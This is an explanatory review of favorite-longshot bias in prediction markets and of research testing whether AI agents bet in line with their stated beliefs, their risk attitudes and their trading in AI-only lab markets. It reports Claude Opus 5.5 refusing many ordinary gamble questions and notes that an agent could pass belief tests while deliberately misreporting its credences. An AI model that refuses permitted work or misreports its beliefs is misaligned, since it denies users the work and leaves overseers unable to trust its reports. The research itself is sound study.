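In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found a similar reversal in bets on a city's highest temperature of the day. Six hours before the temperature peaked, contracts priced between 0.75 and 0.95 paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The cause of the favorite-longshot bias in other markets is either absent here or too weak to offset this overconfidence.

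### Love of risk or misjudged probabilities

A risk-neutral buyer might pay 5 cents for the contract that wins 3% of the time because she thinks its chance is 5%. Another buyer might know the chance is 3% but enjoy long odds so much that she values a prize of 20 times her stake as if it were 33 times. Snowberg and Wolfers show that either explanation can fit any pattern of returns on simple bets that a horse will win.

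Researchers used more complicated bets to test whether the bias comes from misjudged probabilities or love of risk. One such bet is the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If bettors misjudge probabilities, they may judge the first horse's chance of winning, then the second horse's chance of coming second, and multiply the two. When both chances are moderate, the errors are small, so the exacta should not be badly overpriced. If bettors love risk, they respond to the long odds on the whole bet and should accept a much worse return.

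Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both explanations to the prices of simple bets, then used each to predict the prices of the other bets. The explanation based on misjudged probabilities was closer for 58% of 197,551 exactas and 71% of 137,756 trifectas, which require bettors to pick the first three horses in order.

This is good evidence against love of risk as the explanation at the racetrack, but it supports misjudgment only if bettors judge a combination one step at a time. If they misjudged the chance of the whole combination directly, love of risk and misjudgment would predict the same prices.

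Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether a group of longshot enthusiasts caused the favorite-longshot bias on Polymarket. They identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but their return of −22.0% was close to other accounts' −20.3%. The researchers see this as evidence against explanations based on a distinctive taste for risk.

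That inference seems weak, because two people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return, whatever their reasons. Enthusiasts could therefore push up the price of longshots without losing more per dollar than anyone else who buys them.

The evidence against misjudgment as the cause of the bias is harder to dismiss. If traders generally overrated small chances, the clearest errors should appear at extreme prices, and sports markets should be affected too. But on Polymarket the errors were largest at mid-range prices, and sports markets didn't show the usual favorite-longshot pattern.

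### Differing beliefs and limited budgets

The bias can also appear when nobody loves risk and the traders' credences are right on average. Suppose that many risk-neutral agents have £100 each and that their credences are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.8. As in Manski's model, the price equals the share of money held by agents whose credences exceed it. At a price p between 0.6 and 1.0, that share is (1 − p)/0.4, so

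p = (1 − p)/0.4, which gives p = 1/1.4 = 0.714

The price can't stay at 0.80 because a fixed budget buys more of the cheaper contract. At 0.80, half of the agents would want Yes contracts and could afford 125 each. The other half would want No contracts at 0.20 and could afford 500 each. The price of Yes has to fall until enough agents switch from No to Yes. At 0.714, about 71% of the agents buy 140 Yes contracts each and 29% buy 350 No contracts each, so the number of Yes contracts equals the number of No contracts.

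If the mean credence of 0.8 is right, contracts priced at 0.714 pay out 80% of the time. Buyers of the favorite gain 12% on average, and buyers of the longshot lose 30%. The gap between the price and the mean credence is smaller when the agents disagree less. With credences spread evenly from 0.75 to 0.85, the mean is still 0.8 but the price is 0.773.

The economist Mukhtar Ali described a version of this mechanism for racetrack betting in 1977. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) extended it to traders who learn from the price but started with different opinions. When news makes an event more likely, the price of a Yes contract rises, so optimists can afford fewer Yes contracts and pessimists can afford more No contracts. Some former pessimists must switch to Yes for the market to balance. The price therefore rises by less than the news justifies, although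 every trader has updated correctly.

Bürgi and colleagues reach a different conclusion about Kalshi. In their model, traders choose whether to be makers or takers, and their average credence lies some fraction of the way from the true probability to 0.5. A fraction of 9% fits the data well, so when an event has a 5% chance, traders on average put it at about 9%. When they set this fraction to zero, the model predicted that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened. They conclude that some misjudgment is needed to explain the bias.

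However, the Kalshi model rules out the budget explanation by assuming that everyone buys the same number of contracts. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that their effect disappears in a wide range of cases if traders face a limit on contracts instead of money. In the example above, if each agent could buy only one contract, the price would be 0.80, where half of the agents are on each side.

Bürgi and colleagues assume that bets contain equal numbers of contracts. They argue that bets on Kalshi are modest, with a median transaction of $35, and so are unlikely to follow the Kelly formula. But small bets can still contain different numbers of contracts. A trader with a budget of $35 per bet gets 700 contracts at 5 cents but only about 37 at 95 cents.

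Racetrack evidence offers some support for misjudgment, rather than limited budgets, as the explanation for the bias. Snowberg and Wolfers note that models like Ali's and Manski's predict much the same prices for exactas as love of risk does, if bettors treat each exacta as a single gamble. Love of risk predicts those prices poorly, which would then count against these models as well. Nobody has shown that the same holds on Kalshi or Polymarket.

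### Fees, locked-up money and market makers

Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers a fee of 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, before rounding. The fee was 6.7% of the price of a 5-cent contract but 0.35% of the price of a 95-cent contract. Fees therefore reduced longshot buyers' percentage returns more than favorite buyers', even when prices were accurate.

*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models traders with log utility whose credences are right on average. With a fee of 1 cent on every contract, the price stays close to the true probability. Someone who buys a 5-cent contract with a 5% chance of winning pays 6 cents with the fee and loses about 17% on average, while the buyer of a 95-cent favorite loses about 1%. The fee also keeps out the traders with the most accurate beliefs, because their credences are closest to the price.

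In this model, though, longshots are slightly underpriced before fees. Whelan gives an example of a different fee, charged only on winnings, that raises longshot prices above the true probability, but Kalshi's fee did not work that way. On Kalshi, cheap contracts won too rarely to justify their prices even before fees. On Polymarket, longshots returned −5.2% in markets with no reported fee, weighting contracts equally. Fees therefore explain part of longshot buyers' losses, but not the overpricing itself.

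Money locked up in a bet has an opportunity cost, which could keep prices wrong for a long time. Suppose a Yes contract on an impossible event costs 4 cents and will settle in a year. Buying No at 96 cents earns a guaranteed 4.2%. If a trader can safely earn 5% elsewhere, she has no reason to correct the price. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen used this argument to explain why longshots on the exchange InTrade were overpriced long before closing but not shortly before it.

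Le's results partly fit this explanation, because the average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. But the explanation can't account for the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found in the final ten days, because an interest rate of 5% a year amounts to less than 0.15% over that period.

Polymarket provides another test because some of its events let traders use the same money to back several contracts. If locked-up money were the main problem, longshots should lose less in those events. They lost more, returning −7.8% compared with −5.9% in other events, with each contract weighted equally. But the two groups contained different events, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an exchange changed its rules.

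Market makers might cause the bias by protecting themselves from better-informed traders. In a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, a bookmaker with no competitors shortens the odds because some customers may have inside information. This produces a favorite-longshot bias even though ordinary bettors are unbiased. Kalshi and Polymarket have no such bookmaker, since anyone can post an offer and competing market makers would undercut one who charged too much.

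*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) found that Kalshi's makers instead profit from overpriced Yes contracts. In markets about a single company or person, these contracts paid out less often, across the whole price range, than their prices implied. Makers usually sold them to optimistic takers and waited for the outcome, earning an average of 1.9 cents per contract, which was enough to cover their losses to traders with inside information.

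A preference for Yes contracts differs from the favorite-longshot bias, under which a Yes contract at 80 cents should be underpriced. Only about 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in Yes, so if most overpriced Yes contracts are also cheap, a preference for Yes can be mistaken for a preference for longshots. Researchers can separate the two by comparing Yes and No contracts at the same price.

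### What the bias can show about beliefs

A biased price can result from wrong beliefs, from the way traders turn beliefs into bets, or from both:

price − frequency = (price − mean credence) + (mean credence − frequency)

Exchange data reveal only the total on the left. These three invented markets all have a price of 0.714:

| How the agents bet | Mean credence | Price | Share of contracts that pay out |
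|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral with equal budgets, credences from 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.714 | 80% |
| Log utility with equal wealth | 0.714 | 0.714 | 80% |
| Risk-neutral with equal budgets, credences from 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.714 | 71.4% |

An exchange's records would look the same for the first two markets. In the first, the agents are right on average, but their budgets distort the price. In the second, the price equals their average credence, but they are too pessimistic. The third market shows no bias because the agents' excessive optimism exactly offsets the effect of their budgets. Accurate prices in sports betting therefore don't prove that bettors have accurate beliefs.

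An example from Ottaviani and Sørensen shows how reasonable people could produce the second kind of market. Log-utility traders start with credences spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then all see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Someone who started at 0.5 should now have a credence of 0.90. The mean credence rises only to 0.82, because the most pessimistic traders remain doubtful, and the price is also 0.82. If 0.5 was the right starting point, such events will happen 90% of the time, so the price is biased even though it matches the mean credence.

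If prices differ from frequencies by more than chance would allow, then either the price doesn't equal the mean credence or the mean credence is wrong. Researchers need to measure credences separately to find out which. Mantovani and Filippin did this in urn experiments and found that call-auction prices were closer to 0.5 than the mean credence was. This kind of bias can therefore arise when human traders turn their beliefs into bets, but the experiments can't show how much of the bias on Kalshi or Polymarket arises this way.

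### Recalibrating prices

An observer can correct a price using the record of earlier contracts. Using only the slope from his equation, Le finds that a price of 0.70 on a political contract a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. The corrected figure is a better forecast if the past pattern continues, but it isn't an estimate of what the traders believe.

In the first market in the table, recalibration would change the price from 0.714 to 0.80, which equals the agents' mean credence because they are right on average. In the second, it would make the same change, but this would move the price away from their mean credence. In the third, it would leave the price at 0.714, although their mean credence is 0.80. Recalibration recovers the agents' mean credence only when that credence is correct on average, and no one can tell from the exchange's records whether it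 is.

Recalibration has limits even as a forecasting method, because the right correction depends on the subject and the time left. Raising a weather price of 0.75 to 0.89, the correction that fits the political data, would make it a much worse forecast. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise, so an observer who fits a separate correction to every kind of contract risks correcting errors that aren't there.

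Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to temperature markets from December to May and tested it on July markets. The average logarithmic penalty fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, which was not statistically significant. Their correction did not account for the time left, and most prices outside the overpriced favorites were already nearly right.

Recalibration also can't add information that the price lacks. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 play-money markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. These events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than final prices implied, but a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices poorly separated the people who would succeed from those who would fail. If ten such markets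 close at 0.50 and five people succeed, the prices are perfectly calibrated, but no formula applied to them can identify the five.

An observer who wants to infer traders' beliefs from prices would need the traders' stated credences as well as the prices for at least some contracts. The observer could then fit a curve from price to mean credence instead of from price to frequency. That curve could also fail if the traders' wealth, attitudes to risk or spread of opinions changed, even if the old correction for frequencies still worked.

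## Tests of whether an AI agent bets what it believes

The probabilities that AI agents state help to interpret a price only if the agents bet on them. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance but turns down a Yes contract priced at 0.60. The model may not believe the 70%, or it may be risk-averse, have misread the payoffs or have revised its estimate when it received the offer.

All of these explanations fit the same two outputs, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the model bets against its belief. A useful test can't assume that the stated number is the belief. Researchers have avoided that assumption either by inferring the belief from many answers or by looking for behaviour that no agent acting on its stated number could produce.

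### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from many answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average response.

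Each case came with 16 questions, of which three were about the probability of the event and 13 required a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decision questions used four probability thresholds (33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%), each worded in three ways. At 33.3%, one version is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least that high. In another, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third is a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, which is the same gamble as buying a Yes contract at 0.333.

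Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, and that for each decision

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equal −α/β. That value of z is the threshold the model actually uses, which may differ from the one in its instructions.

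On cases kept out of the fitting, the researchers inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, which is some evidence against models using one belief to answer questions and another to act.

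A harder test was to fit the equation on two of the three framings and predict decisions in the third. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate, so someone who has seen how such a model handles thresholds and penalties for errors can predict which bets it will accept. Accuracy dropped sharply for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder plot the probability a model needs before it acts, for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in increasing order of capability. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another framing. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little difference between framings. Smolin and Wilder give no single figure for the size of the effect, and they point out that risk aversion could explain it. A model that needs a credence of 0.45 before it will pay 0.333 for a contract would stay out of markets in which it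 expected to profit.

These results cover only part of what a trader does. Every threshold was one third or lower, so the study didn't test contracts on likely events. The models could accept or decline a bet but not choose its size, and the points had no value outside the prompt. Smolin and Wilder also set the scale of z to match the model's stated probabilities on average. If a model always overstated its credences, its thresholds would shift in all three framings, and an observer could mistake this for a failure to follow instructions. Comparisons between framings avoid this problem because all three use the same z.

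A model's belief can also differ from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded the answer. An operator who asks one copy of a model for its probability while another copy trades may therefore be comparing two beliefs.

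### Information that appears only in the action

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the probabilities look perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 18 have it. It says the other 60 are healthy, but 12 of them have it. The disease rate is 45% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the model must have used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

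Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a formal test. If the stated probability p is the agent's belief, then among cases with the same p, the agent's action should not help predict the outcome, because the action depends on the case only through p and anything else that affects it is noise unrelated to the outcome. This holds whatever the agent's attitude to risk, so an agent does not fail the test for betting cautiously. The test is therefore more useful here than checking whether bets and stated beliefs point in the same direction, as Pal and colleagues did in 2025.

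Yamin and colleagues add a second condition, that as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the event happens. They prove that when both conditions hold, the agent's behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent that believes the probabilities it states, and that when either fails, no such agent could have produced the data.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted outcomes from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together:

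| Model | Average cut in squared error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The second condition held more often, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it. Smolin and Wilder later ran a version of the first test on newer models. Violations in the most capable ones averaged less than 5%, relative to how common the outcome was.

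This is a modest argument for watching what agents do as well as asking them what they believe. If diagnoses can contain information that stated probabilities lack, bets might too, although Yamin and colleagues didn't test bets.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. An agent that always reports the square of its credence would satisfy both conditions, because each report would still correspond to exactly one belief and higher reports would still mean higher beliefs. Yet when it believed 0.70, it would report 0.49 and pay 0.60 for a contract that its report implies is overpriced. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. Comparing an agent's decisions with instructed thresholds, as Smolin and Wilder do, would expose the squared reports, but only if the agent followed its instructions when deciding.

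### Models that play worse than they could

Several studies of games seem to contradict the finding that capable models act on their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games with two possible moves against an opponent that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to recover the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it moved. Then they worked out the best move given that recovered belief.

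In about 95% of games, this best move would have earned more than the model did. That figure counts gains of any size, so the amounts are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Best responses to its decoded belief would have captured 96% of the remaining improvement.

Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the beliefs that models stated in words. This matters because a probe trained on the right answers shows what an outsider can extract from the model, which may not be what the model believes. Some of the failure came from a bias toward the label A. When the best move had that label, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the models preferred the letter itself, not whichever option came first. A trader with this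 bias would move the price of whichever contract was called A.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves but did not consistently raise their payoffs. In longer games, the models at first updated their beliefs by about the right amount after each of the opponent's moves, but later updated them too little. If this carries over to markets, an agent that trades all day may respond too little to the evening's news.

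In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) found even weaker links between stated beliefs and actions in smaller models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including two forms of poker, and stated their beliefs about the opponent's hidden position in a separate call. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, the share of actions that were best responses to the stated belief was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo. In 10 of 38 match-ups where good play required varying the action, the model always took the same one. Kingston and colleagues judged each action by assuming that later moves would follow an equilibrium strategy, so a model that planned to play differently could look inconsistent when it wasn't.

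How much the models could reason before acting explains part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder, whose decision prompts all ask for reasoning first. Sobotka and colleagues instead told the models to reply with a single letter and nothing else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared the two conditions in one model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They defined the gap as

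value of the best action given the belief − value of the chosen action given the belief

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's decoded belief about its location became less precise over the same period, so greater certainty about its location doesn't explain the improvement.

This measurement is rough because it relies on values that Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's own moves. With four possible moves, those values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, so part of the narrowing may come from a better estimate of what the model was trying to do. The gap also didn't close completely, since in three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

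Capability also matters. The weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested also acted erratically. Sobotka and colleagues found that in GPT-5.4 mini the gap largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

The studies also measure different things. An agent that accepts a bet whenever its credence exceeds 0.50, whatever the price, would do well by Smolin and Wilder's first measure, because its choices are perfectly predictable from its credence. It would do badly in a game scored by payoffs, because it turns down good bets priced at 0.20 and takes bad ones priced at 0.80. Only the comparison with instructed thresholds would reveal the error.

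The evidence suggests that strong models with time to reason accept and decline simple bets roughly in line with their beliefs, while small models forced to answer at once often don't. Neither kind of test covers orders in a real market, where a trader chooses a side, a price and a quantity. That gives the trader far more possible actions than the three that GPT-5.4 mini had trouble with.

### Measuring attitudes to risk

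An agent that acts faithfully on its belief may still bet in many different ways, depending on how it treats risk. Research up to 2025 mostly tested models on hypothetical financial choices, and those models are now out of date. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent measurements across a wider range of situations.

They measure an agent's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as a gamble. In the basic version, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The researchers repeat each choice 50 times to find where the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model prefers it to a sure 9 tokens and is indifferent at 10. If the model settles that tie by taking the sure amount, its measured certainty equivalent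 will be about 9.5. A risk-averse model will switch at a lower amount.

OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Smaller versions moved less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 all of them were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more inclined to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could explain their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. In more realistic scenarios, most older models also calculated expected values correctly, but they chose against them because of the scenario more often than newer models did. Among the answers that maximized expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from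 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

That habit weakens when more money is at stake. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the discount each model would accept to avoid the risk, and the relative risk aversion this implies if the payoff is all the agent's money (1 is log utility).

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Implied risk aversion |
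|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% | near 0 throughout |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% | 0 rising to 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 rising to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% | 0.75 rising to 1.9 |

An agent that imagined having other savings would need to be more risk-averse than this to accept the same discount. Comparing the figures still shows that a test with small sums can miss how a model would behave with large ones.

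### Claude Opus 5 and the refusals of Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the models 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or a level of independence for an AI system. Most models were nearly risk-neutral in most of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. Its choices also depended on who would benefit. Its certainty equivalent was 9.48 tokens when choosing for another AI, 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases.

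Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the other leading models they tested, but their own results show the opposite. They measure stability by how much the certainty equivalent varies, so a higher number means a less stable model:

| Model | Variation when repeating the same prompt | Shift when sure amounts appear together or separately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 |
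| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, with the highest number in both columns. Changing the layout moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, more than the difference between choosing for itself and choosing for a human, so any single estimate of its attitude to risk needs a wide margin of error.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as even more risk-averse, but they left it out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every question in at least one set of choices about its own tokens, and up to a third of the questions in some sets of gambles with no story attached. In the scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

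A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount, so nobody has measured a certainty equivalent for this model. The effect of word order suggests that the refusals had little to do with risk. They would still matter in a market, because an agent that declines to trade has no effect on the price, and an observer can't tell from its absence whether it agreed with the price, feared a loss or objected to the question.

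The scenario most like trading, a choice between two funds for a teachers' pension, was also the one that most often made models risk-averse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always maximized expected value in the other scenarios, but here both gave up more than 20% of it to avoid the risk. In the answers that Mikaelson and colleagues quote, Opus 5 acknowledged that the risky fund had the higher expected return but argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers. An agent may therefore bet quite differently on the same belief when it trades a client's savings than when it trades play money.

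### Weak loss aversion

People usually dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. Prospect theory, the account of choice under risk by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, represents this with a loss-aversion parameter. A value of 1 means no loss aversion, and a value of 2 means that someone needs a possible gain of £2 to accept an equal chance of losing £1. Estimates for people are around 2. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated the parameter for nine models from choices between sure amounts and even gambles, with stakes of up to £12. The results ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

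Loss aversion would make an agent's bets less informative by keeping it out of the market. If an agent weights losses λ times as heavily as gains and is otherwise risk-neutral, it buys Yes contracts only when

p/(1 − p) < (1/λ) × q/(1 − q)

and buys No contracts only when p/(1 − p) is greater than λ × q/(1 − q). With a credence of 0.60 and a typical human value of 2.25, it would trade only if the price were below 0.40 or above 0.77. At 1.59, the highest estimate for any of the models, it would stay out between about 0.49 and 0.70. At 1.1, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62.

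Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, chose sensibly, taking the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. But a single parameter is not very informative about Llama 4 Maverick, which rarely gambled in either case, or about the older GPT-4o mini, which took the gamble more than half the time even when it was the worse option.

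Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When asked about one outcome at a time, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices, and the ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the sums of money did. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of its attitude to losses than its answers about how losing would feel.

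### What these attitudes would do to a price

None of these studies ran a market, so their results only suggest what might happen to prices. If AI agents maximize expected value from fixed budgets, they fit Manski's model, in which the price reflects how much money is on each side and doesn't determine the mean credence. The market price would then become harder to interpret as agents moved closer to risk neutrality, even though each agent would be easier to predict.

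A risk-neutral agent that spends its whole budget on Yes contracts places the same bet as a Kelly bettor that is certain of the event. When the credence q is 1, the Kelly formula w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) becomes w/p, which is the number of contracts that a budget of w buys at price p. In a market that also contains Kelly bettors, the risk-neutral agent therefore affects the price as though its credence were 1 if it buys Yes, or 0 if it buys No, whatever its actual credence.

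Suppose agents A, B and C have £100 each and credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.533. The price depends on which of them is risk-neutral:

| Risk-neutral agents | Price if the others are Kelly bettors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| A | 0.567 |
| B | 0.500 |
| C | 0.467 |
| All three | 0.500 |

If an operator moved the risk-neutral model from A's account to C's, the price would fall by 10 percentage points without any change in credences or budgets. Equal budgets guarantee that the price matches the mean credence when every agent is a Kelly bettor, but they would not prevent this fall.

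A model's choices in certainty-equivalent tests may not predict how it would trade. The tests give the model a probability of 50%, whereas a trader has to estimate its own, and a model may be more cautious about a number it isn't sure of. The tests also fix the size of the gamble. A model that maximizes expected value when choosing between two options might still hold back most of its money when it can decide how much to bet, and it would then not fit Manski's description.

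Larger stakes could also change the price. Suppose A, B and C all run on a model whose relative risk aversion rises from 0 to 0.6 with the size of the stakes, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply. If their credences stayed the same, moving from a $10 trial to a $10 million market would raise the price from 0.50 to about 0.52, a much smaller change than the one caused by mixing models.

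## Laboratory markets made up of AI agents

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets to test whether AI agents learn from one another's trades, which tests of single agents can't show. Each market had three AI agents, with £1,000 each, and an LMSR market maker with b set at 100. The agents traded in a fixed order and had one, two or three turns each. The study used eight models, ranging from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

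Every market asked whether a company's profit would exceed a million. The answer depended on three facts about its sales in different countries, and each fact was equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each agent privately learned one or two of the facts. All three knew how the facts determined the answer and who had learned what, so together they had enough information to be certain. Galanis used four versions of the problem:

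| Structure | The contract pays if | Each agent learns | The actual facts | Average of private credences | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are favourable | one fact | all favourable | 0.75 | 1 |
| Medium | all three are favourable | one fact | only agent 3's is unfavourable | 0.17 | 0 |
| Hard | all three are favourable | one fact | all favourable | 0.25 | 1 |
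| Very Hard | exactly two are favourable | two facts | all favourable | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two columns give the prices that belief averaging and information aggregation would produce.

### What each agent has to work out

Suppose a market with the Medium structure opens at 0.50. Agent 1's fact is favourable, so the contract pays only if the other two facts are also favourable, which has a probability of 0.25. Agent 1 buys 110 No contracts and brings the price down to 0.25. If its fact had been unfavourable, it would have pushed the price to 0, so agent 2 can infer that agent 1's fact is favourable. Agent 2's own fact is favourable too, which leaves only one fact in doubt, so it buys 110 Yes contracts and raises the price to 0.50. Agent 3's fact is unfavourable, which makes the contract worthless, so it buys No contracts until the price is almost 0.

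Agent 1 earns £41 and agent 3 earns £69. Agent 2 loses £41, although it made no mistake.

This structure is easier than it looks because agent 3 can ignore the other agents and still set the right price. In the Hard structure, the first two trades are the same, but agent 3's fact is favourable. Agent 3 has to infer both of the other facts from the earlier prices before it can move the price to 1. If it ignored those prices, it would set the price at 0.25.

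In the Very Hard structure, each agent learns the other two agents' facts but not its own. The contract pays only if exactly two of the three facts are favourable. All three are, so it is worthless. But each agent sees two favourable facts and doesn't know whether its own is also favourable, so it starts with a credence of 0.5 that the contract will pay.

If the market opens at 0.50, agent 1 leaves the price alone. If facts 2 and 3 had both been unfavourable, agent 1 would have known that the contract was worthless and moved the price to 0, so at least one of them must be favourable. Agent 2 leaves the price alone too. Agent 3 can now work out fact 3 by considering what agent 2 would have done if it had been unfavourable. Agent 2 would have seen that fact 1 was favourable and inferred from agent 1's inaction that fact 2 was too. It would then have known that exactly two facts were favourable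 and moved the price to 1. Since agent 2 did nothing, fact 3 must be favourable, and agent 3 should move the price to 0.

Agent 3 therefore has to work out what agent 2 would have inferred from agent 1, and its only evidence is that neither of them traded. Galanis adapted this setup from a well-known puzzle about people who can see one another's hats but not their own. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but nothing in their notes suggested that any of them recognized it in the market.

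### Separable securities

In some markets, the price can fail to reflect the answer even when the traders know it between them. Suppose that two traders each see a different fair coin, and a contract pays if the coins match. Whichever side a trader sees, its credence that they match is 0.5, so neither trader has a reason to trade at a price of 0.5. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, calls a contract like this non-separable. A contract is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities and some price, every trader's credence equals that price whatever the trader observes, although the contract's value is still uncertain. Otherwise, it is separable.

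Ostrovsky proves that with a separable contract, the price approaches the pooled probability in every equilibrium. If trading settled at a wrong price, some trader might have information that moved its credence away from that price. That trader could then profit by trading, so the price would not have settled. The result holds even if traders plan ahead and try to hide what they know. It assumes that traders are risk-neutral, start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly and have infinitely many chances to trade.

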